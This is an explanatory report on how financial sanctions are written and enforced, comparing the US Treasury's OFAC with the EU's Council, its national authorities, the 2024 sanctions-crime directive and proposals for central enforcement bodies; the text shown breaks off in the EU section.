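# Sanctions enforcement outside the United States: the EU, the UK and China

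## What does it take to enforce a financial sanction?

A financial sanction is a legal ban on dealing with the money or assets of a named target, or on giving that target financial services. Governments impose such bans on states they regard as hostile, and on people, banks and companies they link to wars, terrorism, weapons programmes or the drug trade. The usual form is the asset freeze, under which nobody may move the target's assets or make funds available to the target, though the target still owns the assets. A transaction ban forbids dealings with a named bank or company but leaves its assets unfrozen. The United States runs the best-known sanctions system. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China each have their own, and governments might one day use any of them to penalise a state or company that broke an AI agreement, meaning an international agreement that limits or sets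 conditions on developing or using AI systems.

People use the word "enforcement" loosely for three different jobs. Ministers and officials write a sanction by setting the rule and choosing the target. Banks do most of the work of applying it, because they hold the accounts and carry the payments. Enforcement in the strict sense is the state's job of finding and punishing those who broke the rule. A government can write sanctions well and still enforce them poorly, so a long list of targets is not evidence that it investigates breaches.

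### One freeze, from the list to the penalty

Suppose the United States sanctions a businessman called Marr for supplying a foreign weapons programme. Marr and the firms connected to him are invented, but the rules come from *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), published by OFAC, the part of the US Treasury that runs and enforces American financial sanctions.

OFAC designates Marr by adding him to a public list of thousands of names. His entry must be precise enough for a bank clerk to tell him from someone else with the same name. One entry in OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026), from 23 November, gives a man's name in Latin and Arabic script, his date and place of birth, his national identity number and the exchange company OFAC links him to.

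Everyone under US jurisdiction must now freeze any of Marr's property they hold. That covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone inside the country, and American companies, including their foreign branches. The link that brings conduct under a country's sanctions law is called a nexus, and it can be a national, a company, a bank or an act on the country's soil.

A bank can easily screen for Marr's own name, but he also owns 60% of Kestrel Metals, a trading company in Turkey that appears on no list. Every sanctions system needs an ownership and control test, a rule for deciding when a company is covered because a designated person owns or controls it. OFAC's version is the 50 Percent Rule: if blocked persons together own half or more of a company, directly or through other companies, the freeze extends to that company. The freeze therefore covers Kestrel, and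 a bank that checks only the published names will miss it. Sanctions can also apply when the 50% threshold isn't met. In December 2025 a lawyer paid $1,092,000 to settle a case over services to a trust that counsel had judged to be outside the sanctions. According to the law firm Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, OFAC held that a sanctioned Russian still had an interest in the trust because a family member was acting as his proxy.

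Now a factory in Brazil buys $2 million of copper from Kestrel and pays in dollars. The money moves like this:

1. The factory tells its bank in São Paulo to pay Kestrel's account at a bank in Istanbul.
2. Neither bank has direct access to the American payment system, so each keeps a dollar account with a correspondent bank in New York. A correspondent bank makes payments on behalf of another bank in a currency or country where the latter has no direct access.
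3. The São Paulo bank's correspondent takes $2 million out of that bank's account and sends it to the Istanbul bank's correspondent. The payment goes through clearing, the process that matches payments between banks and prepares them for final settlement.
4. The second New York bank credits the Istanbul bank, which credits Kestrel.

No American has bought or sold anything. But two American banks have handled the money, and that is nexus enough.

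Both New York banks run software that compares customers and payment messages with the sanctions lists. When the software flags a possible match, an analyst decides whether it is genuine. If a blocked person has an interest in the payment, the bank must freeze it, which in practice means moving the money into a separate, interest-bearing account in the United States. If the deal is forbidden but no blocked person has an interest in it, the bank refuses the payment. If OFAC has issued a licence (official permission for something the sanction would otherwise forbid), the bank may let the payment through. A general licence covers anyone who meets its published terms, while a specific licence covers only the people and transactions named in it. A bank that freezes Kestrel's $2 million must report it to OFAC within ten business days and again every year. The Brazilian factory, which may never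 have heard of Marr, can apply for a specific licence to get its money back.

Prohibited payments can get past a bank's checks for mundane reasons. In October 2026 Bank of America, the second-largest American bank, agreed to pay $11.7 million over 475 apparent violations between 2021 and 2025. According to Mr. Sanctions' *October 13, 2026* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, most of them arose because the bank routed payments using a directory of intermediary banks, bought from an outside vendor, that included banks OFAC had blocked. The bank screened these payments but still sent 403 of them, worth $14.3 million, to or through 35 blocked banks. Some went out before the bank had updated its filter. Analysts cleared others as false alarms, and an automatic rule suppressed alerts that looked identical to ones an analyst had already cleared. On another occasion a vendor's mistake left the bank's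 watchlist out of date for five weeks. The bank found that error only in July 2023, about a month after another American bank further down the chain had stopped one of the payments.

Each bank that handles a payment has a chance to catch it if it is prohibited, so a chain of banks can catch more than any one bank would alone. A payment that bypasses the closely supervised banks avoids most of these checks.

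Government enforcement begins when the state learns of a breach from a bank's report, a confession, a whistleblower or the press. Bank of America had known since March 2022 that blocked banks were in its directory, but it made only one narrow search of its past payments. It established the full extent of the problem after OFAC sent a subpoena in January 2025. OFAC can close such a case with no action, a cautionary letter, a formal finding of violation, a civil penalty or a settlement, or it can refer the case for criminal prosecution. Civil liability is strict, so OFAC need not prove that the offender knew about the breach, though knowledge or recklessness raises the penalty. OFAC can halve the starting figure for the penalty if a firm reports itself. In Britain, the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) handles civil enforcement. In the EU, as the legal information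 site Global Sanctions explains, member states investigate and punish breaches under minimum rules that the EU sets.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

Everything so far concerns primary sanctions, which bind people who have a connection to the sanctioning country. Even a slight connection can lead to a large penalty. Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, bought liquefied petroleum gas from a Dubai trader who said it came from Oman and Iraq, when it actually came from Iran. OFAC (2026) found that Adani had caused American banks to process 32 payments in dollars for the gas, worth about $192 million in total. In May 2026 the company agreed to pay $275 million. The maximum legal penalty was twice the value of the payments.

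Adani had checked its suppliers, their ships and the ship operators against OFAC's list and found no matches. OFAC faulted it for ignoring other signs: prices well below the market, warnings from third parties, and a cargo of fully refrigerated propane supposedly loaded at a port with no facilities for exporting it. Three further cargoes of Iranian gas are not among the 32 violations, because Adani either never completed the payments for them or made them entirely in UAE dirhams, so no dollar payment went through an American bank.

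Secondary sanctions are meant to fill that gap. They penalise foreigners with no nexus to the sanctioning country for dealing with its targets. If the Brazilian factory had paid Kestrel in dirhams through banks in Dubai, it would have broken no American law that applied to it. Washington could still threaten to designate the factory, or to bar the Dubai banks from holding correspondent accounts in New York. OFAC notes that explicit powers to impose secondary sanctions were once limited to a few programmes, chiefly the one on Iran, but have become more common. Even without such powers, most programmes have long allowed OFAC to sanction foreigners who give a target "material support".

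A threat to cut off access works only on someone who wants to keep it. The threat requires a chokepoint, a service or institution that many others depend on and that one government can order to refuse a customer. The American chokepoint is dollar clearing. Europe's possible chokepoints are SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, and Euroclear, which holds and settles securities.

### Six tests of capacity

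Whether a power can use finance against a given target comes down to six questions.

1. Can the power decide? Someone must have the authority to name the target, and must be able to use it before the money has moved. Where many governments have to agree, one of them can hold up the rest.
2. Does its law reach the target, or those who deal with it? This is the question of nexus, of how the ownership and control test treats unlisted companies, and of whether the power is willing to use secondary sanctions.
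3. Does it control something the target needs? A freeze costs little to a person who keeps no assets in the country and has no wish to bank there.
4. Can it detect breaches? Banks' filters do part of this. The rest depends on reporting duties, investigators, and access to records of payments and company ownership.
5. Does it punish them? The maximum in the statute matters less than what offenders actually pay, and how long after the event.
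6. Can it bear the cost and the retaliation? Cutting off a customer hurts the power's own banks and exporters, and a large target can hit back.

Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another. Excellent investigators cannot help a government that cannot agree on whom to designate, and control of a vital service is of little use to a government that is afraid to cut anyone off. A government may also pass these tests against one target and fail them against another. It could have the power to ruin a mid-sized trading company but may have no leverage over a large state that has spent years moving its payments elsewhere.

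### The American benchmark

OFAC is part of the Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, that office had the equivalent of 708 full-time staff in the 2025 financial year, up from 559 in 2021, and Congress gave it $237.7 million for 2026. OFAC's own staff and budget are smaller, since the office also employs intelligence analysts and others. OFAC's workload has grown much faster than its staff, with the annual rate of new sanctions up by more than 1,000% since the attacks of September 2001. The Treasury is also asking for money to replace a case-management system that is near the end of its life.

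By Sidley's count, OFAC announced 17 enforcement actions in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The penalty totals varied far more, from about $49 million in 2024 to over $265 million in 2025. One case, against the venture capital firm GVA Capital, made up 81% of the 2025 total. Adani's settlement in May 2026 was larger than that entire total. OFAC is one of several American enforcers. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts all federal and state penalties and seizures for money-laundering and sanctions violations in 2025 at roughly $940 million. When OFAC settled with Bank of America for $11.7 million, another Treasury bureau fined the same bank $1.2 billion over its money-laundering controls, as Newsroom America reported in *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026). The United States stands out less for the size of its enforcement staff than for dollar clearing,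 which gives OFAC jurisdiction over a gas deal between an Indian buyer and a Dubai seller.

### Why a penalty count is hard to read

A dozen or so penalties a year, from the most feared sanctions office in the world, sounds low. It may not be. In its enforcement strategy the UK Government (2026) points out that where compliance or deterrence works, fewer enforcement actions will follow. That is correct, and it is also what a government with a weak enforcement record would want to believe. The difficulty is plain from the arithmetic:

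penalties = breaches × share detected × share of detected breaches punished

A country that has 100 breaches a year, detects half of them and penalises a fifth of those it detects will issue 10 penalties. A country that has 5,000 breaches, detects 2% and penalises a tenth of those will also issue 10. Nobody can tell the two apart from the number of penalties without also knowing the number of breaches, which no authority has.

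Penalty counts are also hard to interpret because penalties can come years after the violations. The Bank of America settlement covers payments going back to 2021, so a rise in penalties this year may reflect bad behaviour, or good detective work, from several years ago. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, blames the lag partly on a shortage of enforcement staff at OFAC. If that is right, the count is low partly because some cases are still waiting to be resolved.

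Another possibility is that the breaches fall outside the law's reach. By January 2025 the United States had designated over 6,000 people and entities under its Russia sanctions, according to *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO found that Russia had nonetheless got round some of the measures, in part by exporting oil on a "shadow fleet" of tankers. The owners of such ships may have no nexus to the United States, in which case OFAC could not fine them even if it tracked every voyage. GAO also found that the responsible agencies had set no measurable targets for these sanctions and so could not fully assess their progress.

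How cases come to light is probably a better guide to enforcement than how many there are. If most begin with firms reporting themselves, that suggests firms expect to be caught. Adani's case did not begin with a self-report. The company bought Iranian gas from November 2023 to June 2025, American banks processed 32 payments for it, and the imports stopped only after allegations appeared in public. No party to the shipments was on OFAC's list at the time, so even perfect name screening would not have flagged the payments.

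## Who enforces EU sanctions, and what happens when one is broken?

The European Union adopts sanctions, but its 27 member states enforce them. Their governments choose the targets together in the Council of the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, helps draft the rules, publishes guidance on them and checks whether the states apply them. National authorities and courts, not the Commission, have the power to search a company's offices or fine a bank for paying out frozen money.

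### How the Council adopts a sanction

The High Representative, the EU's foreign-policy chief, prepares a sanction together with the Commission. The Council then turns it into law through two separate acts. The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026) and Chambers and Partners' *Sanctions 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describe the sequence:

1. The Council adopts a foreign-policy decision, and every government must agree to it. The decision binds the member states, but it does not yet bind a bank in Lisbon.
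2. If the decision contains economic or financial measures, the High Representative and the Commission jointly propose a regulation to carry them out. Working groups of national officials go through the text.
3. The Council adopts the regulation at the same moment as the decision, so that both take effect together. A regulation binds people and companies directly, without any national law in between.
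4. National authorities grant licences, investigate breaches and punish them. The Commission oversees how they do it.

On 23 April 2026, the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted a decision adding 60 entities to one of the lists in its Russia sanctions. A regulation then made the change directly binding. Such regulations apply to EU nationals wherever they are, to companies set up under a member state's law, and to anyone doing business inside the EU.

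The Commission has published hundreds of answers to questions about what these regulations mean. The auditors found the guidance comprehensive, but it is not legally binding, so a company that follows it has no guarantee that a national prosecutor will read the regulations the same way.

### What one government can block

The Council decides by unanimity, so a single government can block a new sanction. EU sanctions also normally lapse after six to twelve months unless the Council renews them, again by unanimity, so one government can end sanctions that have been in force for years. A government is therefore in a better position to bargain at renewal than when a sanction is first proposed, when its veto would only keep things as they are.

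Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary won concessions both when the EU adopted new sanctions and when existing ones came up for renewal. In 2022 it held up the sixth package of sanctions on Russia until the other governments exempted oil arriving by pipeline and left Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, off the list. In January 2025 it threatened to let the economic sanctions lapse, but gave way after the Commission offered assurances about energy supplies. Two months later the Council took several names off the sanctions list before renewing the rest. Slovakia also delayed the eighteenth package in the summer of 2025 over plans to end imports of Russian gas.

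The vetoes delayed and weakened the sanctions on Russia more than they stopped them. By August 2026 the Council had adopted 21 packages in four and a half years. But nearly all the governments agreed on that campaign from the start. A target with two or three sympathetic governments might never be listed, or might have weeks of warning to move its money.

Hungary's change of government in 2026 removed the most persistent objector, but the unanimity rule remained and member states still disagreed over who should be on the list. Later that year the Council delisted two prominent Russian businessmen, Mikhail Fridman and Alisher Usmanov. Latvia imposed national sanctions on both men the same day, and Estonia followed on 23 September (Hubbes, 2026, *Delisted in Brussels, Sanctioned in Tallinn*). A delisting can result from a political bargain, a defeat in court or a change of mind about the evidence,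 so this one does not prove that anyone threatened a veto.

Hubbes asks whether EU law allows a member state to freeze the assets of someone the Union has deliberately released from sanctions. If it does, a bank with branches in Riga and Luxembourg may have to freeze a customer's money in one city and hand it over in the other.

### About 195 authorities

A national competent authority is a body that a member state has made responsible for applying or enforcing EU sanctions. The European Commission's *National competent authorities for the implementation of EU restrictive measures (sanctions)* gives their names and addresses. The November 2023 edition lists about 195 bodies, counting each separately listed unit. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025), a think tank, puts the number at about 160, a figure it took from a paper published in 2022.

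| Member state | Bodies on the list |
|---|---|
| Latvia | 27 |
| Denmark | 18 |
| Lithuania | 13 |
| Netherlands | 6 |
| Germany | 2 |
| Malta | 1 |

Such totals are poor evidence of fragmentation, though critics often cite them as proof. Latvia's 27 include the patent office, the council of notaries and the inspectorate for lotteries and gambling. Those bodies hold registers or supervise professions that a designated person might use, and most will rarely handle a sanctions case. Denmark lists its criminal investigators, while Germany omits its police and prosecutors, who also handle sanctions crimes. The gap between 2 and 18 reflects differences in how governments filled in the form as much as differences in how they enforce sanctions.

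How a state divides tasks among its authorities matters more than the total number of authorities. In Belgium, the federal treasury handles exemptions from asset freezes, while three regions and a federal ministry share responsibility for export licences. An exporter who also needs to receive a payment from a sanctioned country may have to deal with several of these offices.

### From a bank's alert to a courtroom

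Suppose the Council has also listed Marr, the invented businessman who owns 60% of Kestrel Metals. A trading company in Rotterdam tells its bank to pay Kestrel €300,000, and the bank's software raises an alert.

Like those in New York, the bank must first decide whether the match is genuine, and it does so alone. Konstantinidis (2026), in *When a Sanctions Match Is Wrong*, points out that after one bank clears a customer who only shares a sanctioned person's name, the customer may set off the same alert at the next bank, which cannot simply rely on the earlier finding.

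Here the match is real, because the freeze covers funds that a listed person owns, holds or controls. The bank stops the payment and reports it to the Dutch authorities. If the trading company has a lawful reason to pay, it can apply for a licence. If the company knew about Marr and tried to hide his involvement, it may have committed a crime.

Some cases begin with someone other than a bank. Listed people must declare the assets they hold in the EU, and the European Commission's *Ensuring the implementation of sanctions* explains that failing to do so is a breach. A clerk at the trading company could use the Commission's whistleblower tool, an online channel for anonymous reports of past, current or planned violations. The Commission cannot prosecute, so a useful tip has to reach a national authority.

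Companies that want to report their own sanctions breaches have no easy single point of contact at European level, according to the law firm Paul Hastings, and no unified process for settling a case that involves several states. In a small example that crossed the EU's outer border, TikTok reported possible breaches in 2026 to the British and Irish authorities separately.

The national authority's next step depends on the state. Some states have treated breaches as mere administrative violations while others prosecute them as crimes, according to *Navigating Europe's fragmented sanctions landscape* (2026), an overview by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm. In administrative cases, an agency imposes a fine, which the company can challenge in court. In Lithuania, Dage Capital challenged a €418,677 fine and lost. In criminal cases, investigators gather evidence and a prosecutor brings charges.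 Finnish customs officers, for instance, carried out the preliminary investigation of a company suspected of exporting heavy equipment to Russia in 2022 and 2023.

An official told journalists at Investigate Europe that the Commission often hears of investigations and trials only after they have ended. That makes it hard for the Commission to notice when two member states are working on the same network, or when another has done nothing.

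### Germany, the Netherlands and Latvia

The Commission's list names two German bodies, the central bank (Bundesbank) for money and an export-control office (BAFA) for goods and services. It omits the Central Office for Sanctions Enforcement, which Germany created in 2023 specifically to improve enforcement and which publishes annual statistics. Serious cases go to the criminal courts. Global Sanctions records one in which two German nationals were sentenced for exporting 111 luxury cars to Russia.

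The Dutch system relies more on financial supervision. The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, can fine a bank for weak controls, and the fiscal investigation service, FIOD, investigates suspected crimes. The law firm HFW (2024) reported that the Rotterdam District Court had upheld fines of €718,841.25 and €451,250 over failings in a bank's sanctions checks. De Nederlandsche Bank has also fined ABN AMRO, one of the country's largest banks, €8.5 million for weak controls against money laundering and sanctions breaches.

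Supervision of this kind has an advantage over prosecution, because an inspector who finds that a bank's filter does not work can act without tracing a prohibited payment to a particular target. But supervision covers only the firms that a supervisor licenses. A shipyard or a car dealer has no such inspector, so the Dutch authorities have to build a criminal case, as they are doing in the trial of Damen Shipyards, which is accused of evading the sanctions on Russia.

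Latvia has moved towards centralised enforcement. Its Financial Intelligence Unit, formerly one of the 27, has become the competent authority and now reports on sanctions each year. Latvian courts have given severe sentences to people who supply the Russian military. An Azerbaijani national received 11 years in prison for exporting equipment to it, and a man with Estonian and Russian nationality received three years for trying to ship 10,000 bullets. Penalties for ordinary goods can be modest. One company paid a €39,000 fine for importing 50 packages of Russian timber.

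These cases show what each system can do, but not which of the three catches the largest share of its offenders. A country on Russia's border will have more smuggling than one with a large banking sector, however good its investigators are.

### What the 2024 directive requires

In April 2024 the EU adopted Directive 2024/1226 to bring national criminal laws closer together. Unlike a regulation, a directive does not bind companies directly, so each member state has to transpose it, or write its contents into national law. The directive covers breaches of any EU sanction, so it would also apply to a freeze the Council imposed over an AI agreement.

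States must treat the following as crimes when someone does them intentionally:

- making money or other resources available to a designated person, or failing to freeze what that person owns or controls;
- dealing with a foreign state or its companies where a sanction forbids it;
- trading in banned goods, or providing banned financial or other services;
- circumventing a freeze, for example by moving money to a third party or giving false information about who owns it;
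- letting a designated person enter or cross a member state in breach of a travel ban.

Failing to report a designated person's funds can be a crime too, as can inciting or assisting any of these offences.

The directive requires states to criminalise serious negligence only for trade in military goods and in dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The conduct for which OFAC pursued Adani, buying Iranian gas despite warning signs, might well fall outside this requirement. States can still punish such conduct administratively or pass stricter criminal laws.

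States may also exempt breaches worth less than €10,000 from criminal law. They must add together the value of repeated offences of the same kind by the same offender, so people cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one large payment into many small ones. The underlying regulation still forbids payments that are exempt from criminal law.

For individuals, member states must set the maximum prison sentence at no less than one, three or five years, depending on the offence. Courts can still impose a shorter sentence or a suspended one.

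For companies, a state can define the maximum fine by turnover or as a fixed sum. The maximum must be at least 1% or 5% of turnover, or at least €8 million or €40 million, again depending on the offence. The choice makes a large difference. Take a company with a turnover of €10 billion that commits one of the graver offences:

- maximum under a 5% rule: 0.05 × €10 billion = €500 million
- maximum under a fixed-sum rule: €40 million

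The two methods produce the same figure only at a turnover of €800 million. Above that, a state that adopts the fixed sum and goes no higher sets a much lower maximum fine for large companies, even though it has transposed the directive correctly. Adani's $275 million settlement with OFAC would far exceed that maximum. The state could also confiscate the proceeds of the crime, which narrows the difference in some cases.

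Each state must also name a unit to coordinate its police and its sanctions authorities, give investigators effective tools, protect people who report violations, and collect annual statistics on investigations and prosecutions. Offenders may receive lighter treatment if they provide evidence that the authorities could not otherwise have obtained. The requirement to collect statistics may be among the more useful provisions, because nobody can yet compare the states properly.

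### Which states have complied

Member states had until 20 May 2025 to transpose the sanctions directive into national law. On 24 July, the Commission opened infringement procedures against 18 of them, as Wahl reported in *Infringement Proceedings for Not Transposing Sanctions Directive* (2025). Such a procedure begins with a letter of formal notice. If the state does not satisfy the Commission, the Commission issues a reasoned opinion, which is a final formal demand. It can then take the state to the EU's Court of Justice and ask for financial penalties.

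The European Commission (2026) sent reasoned opinions to Spain, France and Austria in June 2026 and gave them two months to respond. It sent one to Poland in July (European Commission, 2026) and one to Ireland on 1 October. By then it had closed six of the 18 cases.

| Position in October 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| No infringement procedure | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden |
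| Procedure closed | Croatia, Cyprus, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Romania |
| New law in place, procedure still open | Belgium, Czechia, Hungary, Italy, Malta |
| Letter of formal notice, no new law | Bulgaria, Slovenia |
| Reasoned opinion | Austria, France, Ireland, Poland, Spain |
| Not bound by the directive | Denmark |

Denmark has an opt-out from EU criminal law but voluntarily tightened its own law. The Netherlands told the Commission that its existing law was sufficient, and Luxembourg relied partly on the same argument.

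That left seven states without a complete transposing law almost a year and a half after the deadline. They included France, Spain and Poland, three of the EU's largest economies. The Commission judged Austria's changes to its law inadequate. Austria's Justice Ministry put a new draft out for consultation on 11 November 2026, according to News.at's *EU-Sanktionen-Richtlinie verspätet auf Schiene gebracht* (2026).

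Late transposition is a failing, but it is a poor predictor of enforcement, because prosecutors can do a good deal with older laws and a new law can go unused. Poland has no transposing law, yet its tax administration fined a company PLN 20 million (about €4.7 million) for exporting luxury cars to Russia. Spain has none either, but the law firm A&O Shearman describes a significant increase in coordinated raids there since the middle of 2024. Hungary passed its law in 2025, while Orbán was still threatening to veto the sanctions.

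### Do similar offences bring similar penalties?

The luxury car cases come closest to a direct comparison. German courts convicted two individuals, while the Polish authorities imposed an administrative fine on a company. Only the convictions carry a criminal record. The cases may have differed in scale or in how much the exporters knew, so they do not show how each country would have punished an identical offender.

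Fines on financial firms vary even more widely. ABN AMRO's €8.5 million fine is about 46 times the €185,000 that Luxembourg's regulator fined Rakuten Europe Bank for failings in its controls against money laundering and sanctions breaches. Alipay's European arm paid €214,000 in Luxembourg for similar failings. ABN AMRO is a far bigger bank, so a fair regulator would fine it more. Showing that Luxembourg is lenient would require comparing cases of similar size, duration and seriousness.

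There is therefore good evidence that states use different kinds of penalty, but only suggestive evidence that their penalties differ in severity. The directive should reduce the differences in kind, because every state bound by it must now criminalise the conduct it lists. It will do less to reduce differences in severity, because states keep their choice of fining method, their option to exempt small breaches, and their judges' discretion.

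States can also disagree about whether a breach has happened. Investigate Europe found that national authorities regularly interpret the same EU text in different ways. They are especially likely to differ over whether a sanctioned person controls a company. In Sweden, the tax authority concluded that the sanctioned Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska indirectly controls an aluminium plant, Kubal, and froze the plant's funds. An authority in another member state might decide that he does not control a company he is linked to through a similar chain of shareholders. A bank there could then legally pay that company, even though its sister company's funds are frozen in Sweden.

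### Do evaders pick the weak states?

Goods and money can leave the EU's single market through any member state, which allows what lawyers call forum-shopping. An exporter who fears German customs can try to send the cargo through another country, and a shell company can open its account wherever the bank checks customers least.

In a 2026 report based partly on visits to five member states, the European Court of Auditors found that varying national practices create opportunities for forum-shopping, which it called a key risk to the sanctions. It also found that states differ in administrative capacity and do not make full use of the Commission's systems for exchanging information. This is the most authoritative support for the claim that enforcement is fragmented, since the auditors had access to officials and internal documents that outside critics lack.

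The audit has two limits. First, it shows that evaders could take advantage of weak states, but not how many did. To show that evaders choose weak states, an investigator would want to see the same trade shift from one member state to another after the first became stricter, or find messages in which traders discuss where to go. Second, the audit covered trade in goods, not financial sanctions. The risk probably extends to finance, but unlike an exporter, a bank in a lenient member state still needs its correspondent bank in New York, which will run its own checks on any dollar payment. That protection is weaker for payments in euros.

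### What defenders of national enforcement reply

One reply is that the system is young and growing. In September 2025 John Berrigan, the head of the Commission's financial services department, conceded that there was "an implementation issue around sanctions", but said that the Commission and many member states had gone from zero to maximum capacity in a very short time (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Before 2022, few of them had needed a large staff for this work.

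Investigate Europe cites a count by the law firm Duane Morris of 4,000 sanctions investigations across the EU since 2022. The true number could be higher, because France has published no total. These investigations may have led to few punishments, but they show that national authorities are not simply ignoring the problem.

Member states also contribute knowledge. The Brussels Times' *Rethinking sanctions for European security* gives the example of natural rubber. In 2025 Latvia, drawing on Ukrainian research, announced it would seek a ban on rubber exports to Russia, and the EU's twentieth sanctions package restricted them. National police, customs officers and tax inspectors also know their local companies and, unlike officials in Brussels, can search them.

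The defenders' best argument is the effect on trade. The auditors who warned of forum-shopping also found that trade between the EU and Russia had fallen sharply, and that the sanctions had largely stopped direct exports of the goods Russia's military needs most. This happened despite uneven enforcement. Most large companies appear to obey a clear ban even where the local prosecutor is slow. The remaining problem is circumvention, often through countries outside the EU.

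Circumvention is also the hardest violation for national authorities to pursue, because the evidence is spread across several countries. Sascha Lohmann, interviewed in Guildhall's *EU sanctions still suffer from fragmented enforcement despite legal harmonisation* (2026), says cooperation between national authorities in such cases is often time-consuming. He would welcome a stronger European mechanism but thinks its political prospects are limited, because member states are strongly reluctant to hand over more of their powers.

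## Would a central European body enforce sanctions better?

The United States does most of its sanctions work in one office, OFAC, while the EU divides it between the Council, the Commission and the authorities of 27 member states. Reformers want to centralise more of the work but disagree about which part. Some want a new agency modelled on OFAC. Others would give sanctions powers to an existing body, either the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) or the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO). Under a "lead nation" model, a few member states would build strong sanctions units and share their work with the rest.

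The votes needed differ a great deal:

| Change | Treaty basis | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| New agency to supervise and fine companies | Probably Article 114 TFEU, on the single market | Qualified majority in the Council, and Parliament |
| Power for that agency to choose targets | Articles 29 and 31 TEU, on foreign policy | In practice, all 27 governments |
| Sanctions powers for AMLA | Article 114 TFEU | Qualified majority in the Council, and Parliament |
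| Sanctions crimes for EPPO | Article 86(4) TFEU | All 27 leaders in the European Council, and Parliament |
| Lead nations | None needed | The states that volunteer |

The TEU and TFEU are the EU's two main treaties. A qualified majority is usually at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The European Council, where heads of state or government meet, is separate from the Council, where ministers adopt sanctions.

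### An agency on the model of OFAC

In early 2023 Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, called for an EU sanctions agency similar to OFAC. Twelve governments supported the idea, as Rae reported in *EU governments demand OFAC-style agency to tackle ‘massive’ sanctions evasion by Russians*.

An agency with its own investigators could follow Marr's money from Rotterdam to a shell company in another member state without asking a second authority to open a case. It could notice that two countries were investigating the same network. It could also decide once, for the whole EU, whether a sanctioned person controls a company.

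A central European body would have much less freedom than OFAC to choose targets. The Council can already use a qualified majority for decisions that implement an earlier foreign-policy decision, but any government can stop such a vote by citing vital national reasons. An opinion article by an outside contributor to The Brussels Times proposes a further step, in which governments would still agree unanimously to sanction, say, Russia's arms industry, and a more flexible mechanism would then add the individual companies. The Commission already turns certain UN sanctions into EU law, according to the European Commission's *What are sanctions (restrictive measures)*, but the UN chooses those targets. If an agency chose its own targets, it might list a supplier that some member state's factories depend on, and that state's government would want its veto back.

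On 18 November 2026, the Commission announced the EU Sanctions Office, which will be part of the Commission rather than an agency. The announcement came eight days after the auditors published their criticism of uneven enforcement, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Debatte um Schlupflöcher* (2026) presented the office as a response to the auditors. The office will bring together the work of designing sanctions, applying them and countering circumvention. It will give member states faster guidance, shared data and economic analysis, according to The Brussels Times' *EU revamps sanctions strategy with new office and envoy for enforcement* (2026).

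According to BlackSeaNews's *У Єврокомісії створили новий Офіс ЄС з питань санкцій*, the office opens on 16 January 2027 and will cover every EU sanctions regime, so it would presumably handle sanctions imposed over an AI agreement. Its announced tasks do not include searching or fining companies.

The whistleblower tool illustrates what such an office could and couldn't fix. The Commission passed on only 10% of some 2,600 reports to national authorities or the EU's diplomatic service, according to The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026). Most of the rest may have been worthless, but the Commission has no reliable way to learn which kinds of tip lead to a case, because member states don't have to tell it what they did with the reports they received. More analysts could sort the tips faster, but a new legal duty would be needed to make the states report back.

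### Sanctions powers for AMLA

AMLA, in Frankfurt, is the EU's first central supervisor against money laundering. While the EU was negotiating the law that created it, members of the European Parliament from the liberal group Renew Europe proposed amendments to add a "central office" for sanctions. *brussels is pushing for tougher sanctions through an eu level body*, an undated article reposted by godudunews, says the office would have overseen and coordinated national sanctions authorities and gathered intelligence. Rae reported that governments would probably reject Parliament's plan. The EU adopted the law in 2024 without the office.

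AMLA already has a role in sanctions through the rules on banks' internal checks. From July 2027, the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation requires banks to check whether a customer is under an asset freeze and whether a designated person owns more than half of a corporate customer, and to have controls against sanctions evasion. A separate regulation on transfers of funds requires payment firms to have procedures for applying sanctions.

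AMLA can fine the firms it supervises directly for deliberate or negligent breaches of either regulation. Jones Day's *The Sanctioning Powers of the European Anti-Money Laundering Authority* gives the maximum fine for serious, repeated or systematic breaches as €10 million or 10% of annual turnover. AMLA can also order a bank to fix weak controls before anything has gone wrong, and impose periodic penalties of up to 3% of average daily turnover if the bank doesn't comply.

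Suppose one of those banks checks only the published names and lets through the payment to Kestrel Metals. AMLA could fine the bank for its poor checks. The forbidden payment itself, and the Rotterdam trading company that ordered it, would remain a matter for the Dutch authorities.

AMLA is also small and unfinished. When it set out its plan for 2026 to 2028, it had hired 120 of its planned 432 staff, Cyprus Mail reported. It will start selecting 40 high-risk financial institutions in 2027 and supervise them directly from 2028, when it expects to be fully operational. Even at full size it will have fewer people than the 708 in the US Treasury office that includes OFAC, and most of their work will concern money laundering. Widening AMLA's mandate would be legally easier than widening EPPO's, because no single government could veto the change. But the new powers would go to an authority that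 has not yet supervised any banks, and it would have no power over exporters or shipyards unless lawmakers changed its basic role.

### A wider mandate for the European prosecutor

The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which began work in 2021, is the only EU body that can bring criminal charges. It prosecutes crimes against the EU's finances, such as theft of EU funds and cross-border VAT fraud above €10 million. A central office in Luxembourg directs the work, and delegated prosecutors inside the national justice systems investigate and take cases to court. For example, EPPO prosecutors in Berlin, Cologne and Prague are jointly pursuing a network suspected of evading more than €103 million in VAT on luxury cars. EPPO has no jurisdiction over sanctions violations alone, so it could not have prosecuted the same network for selling the cars to Russia if the VAT had been paid.

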